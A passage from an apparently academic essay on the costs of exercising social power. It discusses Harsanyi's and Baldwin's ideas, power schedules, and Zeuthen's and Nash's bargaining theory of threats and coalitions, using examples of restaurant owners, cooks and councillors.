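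Promises have a similar hidden cost. People who learn that A buys off opponents have a reason to become opponents. Baldwin mentions the suggestion, perhaps made in jest, that poor countries had an incentive to keep an internal communist threat alive to qualify for American aid. If one promise leads three more people to seek a payoff from A, its cost includes dealing with them too.

### Changes in A and costs to A

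Baldwin (1971) devoted a separate article, *The costs of power*, to A's costs. The *Editorial Notes* (1971) for the same issue of the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* agreed that studies of social power had relatively neglected the costs of exercising influence. They called for research that compares threats with promises and examines what influence costs as well as whether it works.

In that article Baldwin also compared Harsanyi with Deutsch, who claimed to have introduced the idea of power costs in 1953. Baldwin rejected the claim because, as he explains elsewhere, Deutsch had not clearly separated the changes that an influence attempt imposes on A from its costs to A. For example, a developer who takes up golf to meet a councillor changes how she spends her Saturdays, but she bears no cost from the change if she likes golf as much as what she did before.

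The distinction helps with the pitfalls that Nagel saw in Harsanyi's treatment of costs. Nagel raised them while discussing how weaker parties influence stronger ones. As Baldwin reports the argument, A often has to reward, threaten, inform or monitor B because B is reluctant to do what A wants. Nagel took these actions as signs of B's power over A, since B's reluctance causes them. On this view, the bonus that the restaurant owner pays partly measures the cook's power over the owner.

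Baldwin used Nagel's point against the political scientist Harry Eckstein, who had described two kinds of power as "clearly asymmetric": a criminal's over his victim, and a slow driver's over the drivers stuck behind him. The criminal has to commit a crime to get what he wants, and the slow driver may make himself late for work. In both cases the person exercising power also changes his own behaviour, possibly at considerable cost.

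But a cost that arises from dealing with B does not necessarily show that B has power. Nagel later decided that a weaker party's effects on a stronger one are not generally power, because they may not result from what the weaker party wants. The slow driver, for example, bears a cost for holding up the queue if he arrives late, but the people behind him would have been delighted for him to arrive early. Baldwin replied that the effects do sometimes result from the weaker party's preferences, as when a cook holds out for a bonus because he wants the money.

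The best answer to Nagel is to include every cost that A bears, whoever caused it, and to ask separately whether B has power over A. The bonus of 6 belongs in the owner's cost of power because the owner can no longer spend it on anything else. Whether the cook has power over the owner depends on how much his asking for a bonus raised the chance that he would be offered one. If he threatens to resign unless he gets it, both sides are using threats, and the case is then analyzed as bargaining.

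### Expected and actual costs

In the example, a threat of 6 costs nothing if the cook works and 3 if he refuses, so its actual cost is never 1.2. Anyone using Harsanyi's idea therefore has to decide which figure to report, and the right one depends on the question.

To explain why A tried to influence B, we need to know what cost A expected. In Baldwin's revision of Singer's model, A tries only if A expects the benefits to exceed the costs, and A's estimates may be wrong. Suppose the owner thinks a threat of 6 has a 90% chance of success when the real chance is 60%. The owner will expect an average cost of 0.3 instead of 1.2. The same mistake about a promise of 6 would raise the expected cost from 3.6 to 5.4. Baldwin cited some evidence that influencers do overestimate their chances, and suggested in *The Power of Positive Sanctions* that this might partly explain why they seem to favour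 punishments.

To judge an attempt afterwards, we need to know what it actually cost A. The political scientist James Rosenau wrote that the ultimate test of a technique of control is whether B responds as A intended. Baldwin replied that few people would have called American policy in Vietnam appropriate if it had succeeded only by causing anarchy at home.

The amount of A's power is a difference between probabilities, so its cost should be an average over the same probabilities, rather than A's guess or the result of a single attempt. A threat that raises the chance of compliance from 0 to 0.6 has an average cost of 1.2, even if A was overconfident or B happened to give in this time.

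Records of spending are an unreliable measure of this average, because a successful threat may not appear in them. Schelling remarked that a successful strike may be one that never takes place. Baldwin expected observers to underestimate the importance of threats in domestic politics, where most people comply and the state seldom has to punish them. He expected observers to overestimate it between countries, where more threats fail and A more often has to carry them out.

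### Influence that A enjoys or would have exerted anyway

Some people like having power over others, which affects its cost to them. Suppose imposing the worse shifts still causes the owner 3 units of trouble, but the owner dislikes the cook and gets 2 units of satisfaction from it. The net cost of imposing them is 1, and the average cost of the threat falls from 1.2 to 0.4. It makes sense to count spite this way because, as Baldwin quotes Harsanyi as saying, one of the main reasons for studying A's power is to describe the policies open to A, and a spiteful owner has a less costly threat available.

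This subtraction should not include the value of the cook's work on Sunday. Baldwin lists A's stakes (what A would gain from B's compliance) separately from A's costs. If we subtracted the stakes, every influence attempt worth making would appear to have a negative cost.

If an owner is so spiteful that the satisfaction of punishing the cook is worth 4, while the trouble still costs 3, he gains 1 by giving the cook bad shifts whether or not the cook works. A cook who expects this has no reason to give up his Sunday. Schelling made a similar point about nuclear threats, which deter an enemy only if they carry an implicit promise not to destroy it when it complies. To influence the cook, the owner must convince him that he will be spared if he works. The owner then gives up a gain of 1 whenever the cook works, for an average cost of 0.6, so he bears the cost when the attempt succeeds, as with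 a promise.

The same reasoning applies to a developer who would build the park even if the councillor had no vote. Using the park to influence him costs her nothing, since she gives up nothing she would otherwise have had. But if the councillor knows the park is coming anyway, it gives him no reason to vote yes. She can give him one by threatening to cancel it. If the threat works with probability 0.7, she has to cancel three times in ten. If the park would have left her 1 million dollars better off, the threat costs her 300,000 dollars on average, even though she saves the construction money each time she cancels.

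## Power as a schedule, and whether cheaper power is more power

The amount of power the restaurant owner has over the cook's Sundays depends on the bonus the owner promises. A bonus of 5 gives an amount of 0.5 at an average cost of 2.5, while a bonus of 9 gives 0.9 at an average cost of 8.1. A full description of the owner's power, called a power schedule, would list the amount of power available at each cost.

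### How cost, strength and amount combine

What the owner spends creates an incentive for the cook, and the incentive makes him more likely to work. Let S(c) be the greatest strength that A can achieve at cost c, and let F(S) again be the probability that B's cost of compliance, x, is less than S. The amount of power available at cost c is then

M(c) = F(S(c)) − F(0)

Suppose the owner uses only promises, and x is again anywhere from 0 to 10. A bonus of size s succeeds with probability s/10, so its average cost is c = s × s/10 = s²/10. Solving for s gives S(c) = √(10c), and dividing by 10 gives the schedule M(c) = √(c/10), for costs up to 10. Doubling the amount of power therefore quadruples the cost.

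An influencer can have a better schedule because incentives cost less to provide or because the target is easier to influence. An owner with an empty parking space that the cook values at 6 can offer it at no cost to himself and get an amount of power of 0.6. Another owner may do just as well because the cook has no plans for Sunday.

The schedule resembles a firm's production function, which shows the largest output the firm can get from each combination of inputs, such as the most loaves a bakery can make from given amounts of flour and bakers' time. Both show the best possible result, so a clumsy influencer will get less than the schedule shows, just as a clumsy baker will make fewer loaves.

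Treating power as a schedule helps to sort out what Baldwin, in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), called "the paradox of unrealized power", in which a country with vast resources fails to get its way. One common explanation is that the country had good cards but played them badly, for example because its army had tanks but did not know how to use them. Such a country gets less than its schedule allows. Baldwin preferred to say that the country had a great bridge hand but was playing poker, meaning that its resources suited a different task. The ability to deter an attack on one's homeland differs from the ability to win over people in a distant country, and each has its own schedule. Likewise, an employee might get the boss's attention with a smile but have to threaten to quit to get a raise.

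Baldwin added that political resources are much harder to exchange than economic ones. The owner of an oilfield can easily convert it into a factory, but a government cannot easily turn the means to deter a nuclear attack into leadership of the Third World. This difficulty affects what a government gives up to exercise power, as well as what it achieves. It gives up little by relying on missiles that have no other use, whereas money spent on influence could always have been spent on something else.

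### Schedules that cross

A residents' association and a builder each want the same councillor to vote for a new bus route. She would never vote for it if left alone, so each side's amount of power over her equals the probability that it gets her to vote yes. Several members of the association know her, and a few evenings of calls raise that probability somewhat, but further calls add little. The builder doesn't know her but could pay for a passenger survey to address her main objection. The figures are invented, and cost means the dollar value of whatever each side gives up.

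| Cost | Association's amount of power | Builder's amount of power |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dollars | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 4,000 dollars | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The association has more power at 1,000 dollars and the builder has more at 4,000, so neither is more powerful at every budget. If both amounts rise evenly between those costs, the schedules cross at 2,000 dollars, where each side's amount of power is about 0.37.

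Whether the builder or the association has more power depends on which budgets the researcher thinks matter. Over all costs from 1,000 to 4,000 dollars, the builder's average amount of power is 0.5 and the association's is 0.4. Over costs from 1,000 to 2,000 dollars, the association's average is higher, at 0.33 compared with 0.23. Dividing cost by amount doesn't settle the question either. The association's cheaper level of effort costs about 3,333 dollars per unit of probability, compared with about 4,444 dollars for the builder's survey, but someone who needed to be nearly sure of the vote would still rather be in the builder's position.

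Power at a point is one entry in a schedule, with a single cost, strength and amount. Observers usually see only the point an influencer chose, and the choice depends on the stakes. If the vote is worth 3,500 dollars to each side, the association will spend 1,000 dollars, because 0.3 × 3,500 is 1,050. The builder will do nothing, because even a 0.9 chance is worth only 3,150 dollars and would cost 4,000. An observer will think only the association has any power. If the vote is worth 5,000 dollars to each, the association will still spend 1,000, but the builder will pay for the survey and get an amount of 0.9. It will then look three times as powerful as the association, although neither schedule has changed.

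In *Various Concepts of Power Equivalence Among Ostensibly Unrelated Approaches* (1976), Donald Wittman remarked that Dahl either did not consider costs or implicitly assumed they were the same for everyone. Equal costs would make Dahl's comparison of two influencers fairer, but the result could still depend on the level of cost, as it does for the association and the builder. Comparing whole schedules avoids this problem. Wittman cites a 1970s chapter by Hayward Alker on political capabilities "in a scheduled sense", so the idea had a name by then.

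### Whether cost belongs to power or to the decision to use it

In *Power and International Relations*, Baldwin attributes to Harsanyi the suggestion that an actor who can exercise influence at little cost has more power than one who can do so only at great cost. Many people would agree when they think about effortless power. In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, Abizadeh (2025) describes a mafia godfather whose henchmen guess and carry out his wishes without a word from him. Lesser mafiosi, who have to plead, cajole and bribe, envy his power.

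John Stuart Mill's marriage suggests that power is not necessarily greater when it is less costly to use. Victorian law gave Mill arbitrary power over his wife, which he deplored and perhaps refused to use. Abizadeh argues that he still had the power, because he could have got his way if he had wanted to. Using it would have had a high cost to Mill's conscience, while a husband without scruples could have used the same legal rights at little cost. But it would be odd to say that the law gave Mill less power than that husband, since only Mill's opinions protected his wife.

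By contrast, most people would say that a husband had less power over his wife if he knew that her brothers would ruin him for mistreating her. A change in his opinions would not remove this external obstacle. We should include Mill's scruples in his costs, as we did the restaurant owner's spite, when we want to predict what he would do, but not when we want to judge how vulnerable his wife was.

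Researchers who measure voting power have had a similar dispute. *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* replies to critics who think that power is a "generic ability", and that a measure of a player's power must therefore ignore that player's preferences. The paper rejects this exclusion as dogmatic, and points out that other research on voting procedures takes for granted that preferences should be used and debates only which ones. Anyone who accepts the exclusion must also reject A's costs in utility, because they depend on what A wants. The price of a passenger survey is less open to this objection, because it is the same for every buyer.

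The political theorist Brian Barry, who published "Power: An Economic Analysis" in 1976, is among the writers Baldwin cites for the view that both parties' costs matter in assessing influence. In a later article, which *Power and Luck* (2012) discusses, Barry defined luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying" and decisiveness as the increase in that probability "if you try". Luck and decisiveness closely match Dahl's p₂ and M, and neither definition mentions cost. But "if you try" does not specify how hard. The builder's decisiveness is 0.1 with a small effort and 0.9 with a large one, so Barry's definition gives one number only for a given level of effort. This is a good reason to include cost in the description of power, even for people who think the decision to incur it is a separate matter.

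Effortless power raises a further difficulty. Suppose the godfather says nothing, but the henchmen will smash a rival's windows with probability 0.9 if he would like them to and 0.05 if he would not. When he would like it done, an order could raise the probability by at most 0.1, so he has very little power by Dahl's measure. Abizadeh cites Goldman's (1972) *Toward a theory of social power*, among others, for the view that power must operate through actions. On that view, the godfather exercises no power until he gives the order. Barry similarly wanted to separate people who do well by exercising power from those who benefit passively from what others do.

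Abizadeh instead asks whether the outcome would occur if the agent favoured it. We can measure this by how much more probable the outcome is when the godfather favours it than when he does not. The difference is 0.85, and it costs him nothing, so his schedule starts at 0.85 instead of 0. A glazier who profits from the broken windows is merely lucky, because the henchmen would do the same whatever she wanted. The comparison therefore preserves Barry's distinction between power and luck in the glazier's case without requiring the godfather to act.

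Wittman tried to show that several apparently unrelated approaches to power are equivalent, although Riker had called some of them mutually exclusive. Like Harsanyi, he split power into an amount and a strength, but he warned readers not to confuse his terms with Harsanyi's. His amount of power concerns changes in the outcome, not in B's behaviour. In his example, if A has only a 50 per cent chance of being able to harm B, the amount is 50 per cent and A's "gross power" is half what it would be if A were certain to succeed. Wittman's gross power can equal Harsanyi's strength of power. Suppose A threatens this harm as the penalty for refusing, and B would lose 10 if harmed. A's gross power is then 5, which is also B's expected loss from refusing, and that expected loss is the strength of A's power in Harsanyi's sense.

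Wittman's focus on outcomes also covers cases where A needs nobody's compliance. He thought Harsanyi's approach would miss the greater power of a player who can change the result by changing his own behaviour. For example, a landowner who can dam a stream can leave the farm below without water whatever the farmer does. A schedule can include such power if it lists the probability of the outcome at each cost, instead of the probability that B takes a particular action.

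Baldwin treats costs as one dimension of power, alongside scope, domain, means and weight (the probability that A affects B's behaviour). An actor's power can increase on one dimension while it decreases on another. Baldwin notes that some writers also think A has more power if it can get B to do something costly for B. Money provides a common standard of value for measuring purchasing power, but no such standard exists for adding the dimensions of power together, so he expects any estimate of an actor's overall power to be controversial.

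He is right about the total, but a partial ranking is still possible. If one influencer gets at least as much as another at every cost, and more at some costs, we can reasonably say that the first has more power over that act by that target. In this sense, cheaper power is more power. But whoever spends less on a particular occasion is not necessarily more powerful, as the association's 1,000-dollar effort shows. Separating result from cost also helps in judging policy. Baldwin (2000) complained in *Success and Failure in Foreign Policy* that analysts did not even share an understanding of what success meant. Two governments that change a rival's behaviour equally have been equally effective, but one may have paid far too much.

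### The rich influencer

Suppose a nurse and a billionaire both want the councillor's vote. The nurse can get an amount of 0.5 by giving up 1,000 dollars of paid shifts, and the billionaire can get the same amount by spending 3,000 dollars. The nurse's power is cheaper in dollars, but she may have to cancel her holiday, while the billionaire will not notice the money. If we measure cost by the utility each loses, the billionaire's power is probably cheaper.

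Wealth is one reason some people get their way more easily than others, so a measure of power should reflect it somehow, even though one could object that the cost in utility then measures wealth, not power. A more serious problem is that utility has no common unit. Multiplying all the nurse's utilities by 10 changes none of her choices, but if her loss was 2 and the billionaire's was 3, hers becomes 20. To say which of them gave up more, we need an interpersonal comparison, a judgement about how one person's loss compares with another's. Most people would make that judgement confidently about a nurse and a billionaire, but it would be much harder for two people with similar incomes.

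Wittman suggested measuring harm and costs in money, which he thought more measurable than "elusive utility". The schedule then shows how much power each side can get at a given dollar cost, and wealth can limit how far along it someone can go. If the association has only 1,500 dollars, it can get at most about 0.33. At that cost the builder would get only 0.23, but the builder can afford to go up to 0.9.

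Budgets alone would be a poor measure of power, because the association and the builder get very different results from the same 4,000 dollars. Peter Morriss called reducing power to resources the "vehicle fallacy". Dowding replies that this need not be a fallacy if one measures the resources correctly. Adding a schedule to the budget meets Morriss's concern in this case, because it shows what the money can achieve with this councillor.

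Dollar costs have a drawback too, since they make the nurse's cancelled holiday look like a smaller sacrifice than the billionaire's unnoticed payment. It is safer to compare each person's cost with what he or she stands to gain. If the nurse's loss is half the value she places on the vote, it remains half whatever unit we choose for her utility.

The objection also doesn't apply to comparisons within one person's life. If the nurse inherits a fortune and her preferences stay the same, giving up 1,000 dollars will cost her less utility than before. So we can say that her power has become cheaper without comparing her to anyone else.

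### Comparing strength across targets

The strength of power over different targets also lacks a common unit. The park, which put 5 units at stake, is a stronger incentive than the telephone call, which put 0.5 at stake, only if we judge that the second councillor cares less about the permit than the first does. Multiplying all her utilities by 10 would make her figures the same as his without changing any of her choices.

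Changing the unit does not affect the amount of power, which is 0.5 for both councillors, or the ratio of the strength S to the cost of compliance x. If the restaurant owner offers the cook a bonus worth 6 for a Sunday that costs him 3, the incentive is twice his cost. If the owner's offer to a waiter is worth 20 on the waiter's own scale, and working would cost him 40, the incentive is half his cost. The cook will therefore work and the waiter will refuse, and the owner would have to double the value of the waiter's incentive just to match his cost. We can conclude this without comparing a unit of the cook's utility with a unit of the waiter's.

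Money also gives a common unit for comparing targets, but the size of a penalty alone doesn't predict whether they will comply. A 200-dollar fine has the same strength in dollars for a student and a surgeon. To predict what each will do, we also need to know how much each would pay to avoid doing what the fine is meant to make them do. If the act takes an afternoon, the surgeon may value that time at 1,000 dollars and pay the fine, while the student may value it at 50 dollars and comply.

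Adding up power over many people creates the same problem if we sum their utility losses, because the total depends on the units chosen for each person. Counting extra votes avoids this problem. An influencer whose amount of power over each of ten councillors is 0.5 can expect five more yes votes than without the attempt, however much each councillor stood to lose by refusing.

Comparisons are therefore most reliable when two influencers want the same act from the same target and their costs are measured in dollars or hours. The two developers need votes from different councillors, so the one who telephoned may have succeeded because her councillor was easier to persuade. To tell which developer has more power, we would need to know what each could get from the same councillor at several levels of cost.

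## Power on both sides: threats, costs and bargaining

In the examples so far, the restaurant owner has set the terms and the cook has only accepted or refused them. But a cook who could easily find another job might threaten to resign, or offer to train an assistant in return for fewer Sundays. The owner would then have to decide what to ask for as well as how hard to press for it, and the two might settle on one Sunday a month instead of four.

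A measure that starts from a fixed act does not suit this case. Suppose the owner wanted the cook to work four Sundays a month, the cook wanted to work none, and they agreed on one. If the act is working at least one Sunday, the owner's amount of power is close to 1. If the act is working all four, it is 0. Neither figure shows how much the cook's threats reduced the owner's demand. The strength of power, r + t, also omits this, because it includes only the pressure on the cook.

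Harsanyi developed a separate measure of strength for such cases, based on bargaining theory. That theory's two main sources were a rule about who gives way first and a set of conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet.

### Zeuthen's rule for who concedes

The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen published the rule in 1930, with wage talks between employers and workers in mind. Suppose that a Sunday banquet would leave 100 dollars after the owner has paid for the food and compensated the cook for his lost day. If the two cannot agree on how to share the money, there is no banquet and neither gains anything. For simplicity, assume each person's utility equals the dollars they receive.

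The owner proposes to keep 80 and give the cook 20. The cook proposes 40 for the owner and 60 for himself. The owner can accept 40, or hold out for 80 and risk a breakdown. Holding out is worthwhile if the chance of a breakdown is below one half, because a one-half chance of getting 80 is worth 40. The cook can accept 20 or hold out for 60, which is worthwhile if the chance of a breakdown is below two thirds. Under Zeuthen's rule, the party that can tolerate less risk makes the next concession, so the owner has to demand less.

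If the owner comes down to 58, the highest risk the owner would accept falls to (58 − 40)/58, or 0.31. The cook's falls to (60 − 42)/60, or 0.30, so the cook concedes next. The two continue until they meet at 50 each.

Harsanyi (1956), in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, compared Zeuthen's theory with those of the economist John Hicks and the mathematician John Nash. According to Bishop (1964), in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining*, Harsanyi restated Zeuthen's theory in modern utility terms and showed that it leads to the same settlement as Nash's, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains.

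A little algebra shows why. Let A's proposal give gains of a₁ to A and b₁ to B, and let B's proposal give them a₂ and b₂. A will accept a risk of up to 1 − a₂/a₁, and B will accept a risk of up to 1 − b₁/b₂. A therefore concedes when

a₂/a₁ > b₁/b₂

Multiplying both sides by a₁b₂ gives

a₂b₂ > a₁b₁

So the party whose proposal has the smaller product of gains concedes. In the example, the product is 80 × 20 = 1,600 for the owner's first proposal and 40 × 60 = 2,400 for the cook's, so the owner concedes. The owner's second proposal raises the product to 58 × 42 = 2,436, just enough that the cook must concede next. The products keep rising until they reach the maximum of 50 × 50 = 2,500.

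The proof shows what happens if people follow the rule, but they may not. Saraydar (1965), in *Zeuthen's Theory of Bargaining*, objected that Zeuthen's bargainers "almost perversely ignore" earlier offers and consider only total surrender. The owner weighs 80 against 40 and never asks whether the cook might accept 30. The cook has seen the owner come down from 80 to 58 but does not expect a further concession. Saraydar's own model of the same kind only narrows the wage to a range, not a single figure.

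Bishop had a different complaint, about how long strikes and wage agreements last. Hicks's theory took this into account, so Bishop combined the two theories, although he agreed with Harsanyi that Hicks's was the weaker.

### Nash's solution of 1950

Nash (1950) reached the same settlement in *The Bargaining Problem* without describing any sequence of offers. He imagined two highly rational people who have equal bargaining skill and know each other's preferences fully, and asked what agreement they could reasonably expect. He imposed three conditions on the answer. No other available agreement should be better for both of them. Ruling out agreements they would not have chosen anyway should not change their choice. If their positions are interchangeable, they should gain equally. The answer should also not depend on the units used to measure each person's utility.

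Only the agreement that maximises the product of the gains meets all these conditions. Nash's proof first chooses units in which each party gains exactly 1 from that agreement. No other available agreement can then give the parties more than 2 in total, because a lottery between such an agreement and the first one could give a product above the maximum of 1. All the available agreements therefore lie inside a larger, symmetrical set in which the total never exceeds 2. In this larger set, the first and third conditions select a gain of 1 each. By the second condition, the parties still choose that agreement when the extra agreements are unavailable.

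In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Using Nash's utilities, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. Bill gives up the ball even though it is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack, because without money he has few other ways to compensate Jack for the pen. If the utilities were dollars and the boys could also pay each other, Bill would keep the ball. They would make the trades with the largest joint gain, $18, and Bill would pay Jack enough to leave each of them $9 better off.

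In the barter version, multiplying all of Bill's utilities by 10 multiplies every product by 10, so the same trade still has the highest product. The solution can therefore predict a bargain without comparing Bill's utilities with Jack's. Saying who gained more from the bargain would require that comparison, which raises the same difficulty as the nurse and the billionaire.

According to *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024), the main drawback of this approach is that conditions on the final agreement do not show real negotiators how to reach it. Zeuthen's rule does, and Harsanyi's proof is valuable because it connects the rule to those conditions. But both leave out the ability to affect another person's well-being without their consent, which matters for power. Nash assumed in 1950 that neither person had this ability. Under this assumption, Jack can refuse to trade, but he cannot break Bill's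 bat. The assumption does not fit the restaurant owner, who can give the cook worse shifts.

### What a threat is worth

Nash's first solution takes the payoffs from disagreement as given. Rausser and Swinnen consider this a drawback for the study of politics, because the parties can often choose what to threaten. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to cover threats. In an earlier version, which RAND issued in 1950, Nash explained that he derived the solution both from general conditions and from a model of the negotiation itself.

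Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, describe the model for cases in which the parties can pay each other. Each party first declares what it will do if the talks fail. These two threats determine the disagreement point, which is the payoff each party will receive without an agreement. The parties then cooperate to maximize their total payoff and split the gain over the disagreement point equally.

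Let v be the total, and let dA and dB be the disagreement payoffs. An agreement creates a gain of v − dA − dB. A gets dA plus half of this gain, so

A's share = dA + (v − dA − dB)/2 = (v + dA − dB)/2

Maximising the product of the gains gives the same result, because two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal.

For the banquet, v is 100. If failure only means that there is no banquet, dA and dB are both 0 and the owner gets 50. Suppose the owner threatens the cook with worse shifts, and carrying out the threat would make the cook lose 30 and the owner lose 10. Then dA is −10, dB is −30, and the owner's share is (100 − 10 + 30)/2 = 60. If the worse shifts would disrupt the kitchen enough that the owner also lost 30, the share would be (100 − 30 + 30)/2 = 50, and the owner would gain nothing from the threat. If the owner would lose 40, making the threat would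 lower the share to 45.

If the strength of A's threat, s, is what it would cost B, and c is what it would cost A, then A's share of the banquet money is 50 + (s − c)/2. A threat helps A only if it would hurt B more than A, and it then raises A's share by half the difference. This formula comes from Nash's solution and illustrates Harsanyi's idea of two-sided strength, but it is not Harsanyi's own measure.

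When the cook could only accept or refuse, the owner paid for a threat only if it failed, so a threat that was sure to work cost nothing. In the bargain, nobody carries out the threat, but its cost still lowers the owner's share, because an owner who would lose heavily from a breakdown has more reason to settle. Enlarging a threat that was already sure to work gained the owner nothing before, but in the bargain each extra 2 dollars of harm to the cook, at no extra cost to the owner, moves another dollar to the owner.

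If the threat is severe enough, B ends up worse off than if the two had never met. Suppose the owner could do the cook 130 dollars of harm at a cost of 10. The owner's share would then be 110. The cook would work at the banquet and also lose 10, and would accept this because the alternative is losing 130.

The cook can also make threats. Suppose he threatens to walout during the next busy weekend, which would make the owner lose 24 and the cook lose 4. If both carried out their threats, each would lose 34 in total, so the bargain returns to 50 each. Neither can safely drop their threat, because the owner would get 60 if only the cook dropped his, and 40 if only the owner did. When both sides can choose among several threats, A chooses the one that makes dA − dB as large as possible, and B chooses the one that makes it as small as possible.

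A good alternative can strengthen a person's bargaining position just as a threat can. If the cook could work elsewhere that Sunday and earn 20 more than the lost day is worth to him, dB is 20. His share rises from 50 to 60, although he has threatened the owner only with his absence. Emerson would say that the cook has become less dependent on the owner.

### Leaving out the cost of a threat

An older way of valuing a player's position goes wrong because it counts what a threat does to B but not what it does to A. It starts from the payoff each player can guarantee, whatever the other does. Kohlberg and Neyman compare it with Nash's solution in a small game. If A cooperates, B chooses whether A gets 1 and B gets 5, or A gets 2 and B gets 4. If A refuses, both get nothing. Together they can get at most 6.

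A can guarantee 1 by cooperating, and B can guarantee only 0, because A might refuse. The older method therefore gives A (6 + 1 − 0)/2 = 3.5 and B 2.5. But A secures the 1 only by cooperating and keeps B at 0 only by refusing, and cannot do both at once. In Nash's solution, A's best threat is to refuse, which would leave both with 0, so each gets 3.

Kohlberg and Neyman then change the game so that A loses 1 by refusing if B picks the first of the two options. Nash's solution then gives A (6 − 1 − 0)/2 = 2.5 and B 3.5. The older method still gives A 3.5, even though carrying out the threat now hurts A more, because A can still guarantee 1 and B can still guarantee only 0.

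Shapley's 1953 value rests on the older method. Kohlberg and Neyman quote his acknowledgment that this method cannot distinguish threats "that damage just the threatened party" from threats that damage both parties. Harsanyi proposed a modified value in 1963, based on Nash's treatment of threats. Kohlberg and Neyman prefer it because it accounts for the damage to the party that makes the threat.

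Kohlberg and Neyman apply Shapley's and Harsanyi's methods to two firms that plan to collude. Either firm can threaten to flood the market and wipe out the other's profit. Suppose the low-cost firm would earn 100 as a monopolist and the high-cost firm would earn 60. Shapley's method splits the joint profit of 100 equally. Harsanyi's gives the low-cost firm 70 and the other 30, because flooding the market hurts a firm more when each unit costs it more to make. Kohlberg and Neyman call the equal split "nonsensical", and they seem to be right.

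### Groups in which everyone has some power

Harsanyi's second paper of 1962 deals with groups whose members all have some power over one another and over what the group does. He described the amount of a person's power in such a group as, roughly, the probability that the person can get the group to adopt joint policies that match his or her preferences. The strength of a person's power reflects the incentives he or she can give the others to accept a proposal and, more generally, the person's bargaining position against them.

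A member who likes whatever the group decides is lucky in Barry's sense but does not count as powerful on this definition. The strength and amount of power can differ in a group, as they did for the cook.

Harsanyi defined strength using his own bargaining model for games with any number of players. He regarded the result as a generalisation of Shapley and Shubik's measure of voting power. Riker explains their index by considering every possible order in which voters could join a coalition one at a time. In each order, the pivotal voter is the one whose arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. A voter's index is the share of orders in which he or she is pivotal.

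Suppose three parties share a council. P has 2 votes, Q and R have 1 each, and a proposal needs 3 votes to pass. The three parties can be arranged in six orders.

| Order of joining | Pivotal party |
|---|---|
| P, Q, R | Q |
| P, R, Q | R |
| Q, P, R | P |
| Q, R, P | P |
| R, P, Q | P |
| R, Q, P | P |

P is pivotal in four of the six orders and each of the others is pivotal in one, so the indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. P has half the votes but two thirds of the power because nothing can pass without P, while P needs only one of the other two.

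Harsanyi connected the index with the strength of power, although it seems to measure the amount because it counts how often a vote makes a difference. The connection with strength makes sense if the parties are dividing a prize, such as a budget of 100. A party that can turn defeat into victory can ask for a large part of the budget in return, and the index is the share it can expect. If a coalition can only win the prize or fail to win it, a theory of bargaining in groups needs only the voting rule. A more general measure also has to cover groups whose members can reward and punish one another in other ways.

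Harsanyi's modified value differs from his 1962 measure but belongs to the same line of work. Kohlberg and Neyman's formula for it uses the largest margin by which each possible coalition can be sure to do better than everyone outside it. To get a player's value, the formula averages these margins over the coalitions of each size that include the player, then averages the results across sizes.

P alone can block Q and R but cannot pass anything, so the margin is 0. With either partner, P can take the whole budget, so the margin is 100. The margin for all three together is also 100. P's value is (0 + 100 + 100)/3, or about 67, the same two thirds as before.

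Now suppose voters blame P for any deadlock, which costs P the equivalent of 30 units of the budget. P's margin when it stands alone against the other two falls from 0 to −30. P's value becomes (−30 + 100 + 100)/3, or about 57, while Q and R rise from about 17 to about 22 each. The Shapley–Shubik index stays at 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 because the votes and the quota are the same.

The index thus leaves out what it costs a party to block a proposal, how much each party wants the budget, and any favours a party can offer or penalties it can impose outside the vote. If R could appoint Q's leader to a well-paid post, R's index would still be 1/6. Such facts are essential for judging how much power R has today, though someone writing a constitution may want to ignore them because the parties and their resources will change.

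### Permits and rival applicants

Kohlberg and Neyman use the same formula to estimate how much an official could extract in bribes, which reverses the position of our two developers and their councillors. Suppose an official decides on a single permit that is worth 100 to one developer, and gains nothing from granting or refusing it. The official's value under the formula is 50. If four developers each want a permit worth 100 and the official can approve them all, there are four separate bargains of this kind. If the official can approve only one, the official's value from that permit rises to 80, because each applicant knows that another can take its place.

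The official's power also depends on who else has to agree, even when the official's legal authority to say yes stays the same. Suppose a great many firms seek approval and a regulator has to approve all of them or none. A single regulator can expect about a quarter of the total profits. If two regulators must both agree, they can expect about 42 per cent between them. If the approval of either is enough, they can expect only about 8 per cent, since one regulator's refusal no longer blocks approval.

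Theorists still disagree about how to count the threats of coalitions. Ray and Vohra (2024) set out conditions under which such threats only set the minimum a coalition will accept, and do not raise its share in the way that a disagreement payoff does. Suppose three partners can earn 100 together, the first two can earn 40 without the third, and no other group can earn anything. Harsanyi's modified value gives the first two 40 each and the third 20. On Ray and Vohra's approach, each partner gets a third, because an equal split gives the first two about 67 together, more than the 40 they could earn by leaving, and so their alternative has no effect.

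The disagreement is partly about whether the first two partners' threat to leave is credible. They would lose money by leaving an equal partnership, so the third may reasonably doubt that they would do it. Harsanyi's value still lets them gain from the possibility of leaving.

### Threats that nobody would want to carry out

The same doubt applies to the restaurant. Once the talks had failed, the owner would only lose by carrying out the threat. If the cook ignores the threat for that reason, the owner will get 50, not 60.

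Kohlberg and Neyman agree that a theory of pure competition would treat such a threat as "incredible". In their small game, that theory predicts that A will cooperate and accept 1 while B takes 5, because refusing would leave A with nothing. But they argue that when people are working out a deal, openly or tacitly, B cannot ignore A's ability to refuse. This is plausible for partners who will meet again, but less so for strangers who will not.

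The owner can still make the threat credible by making it costly to back down, as in the one-sided case. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling concluded from such tactics that power over an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself.

He imagined a buyer who would pay up to 20,000 dollars for a house. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit 5,000 dollars if he pays more than 16,000. Without the bet, Nash's solution would put the price at 18,000 if the seller will accept any price from 16,000 up. After the bet, paying 18,000 would cost the buyer 23,000 in all, so he would walk away. The seller can only sell at 16,000 or not sell, and the buyer has gained 2,000 dollars by making it worse for himself to pay more.

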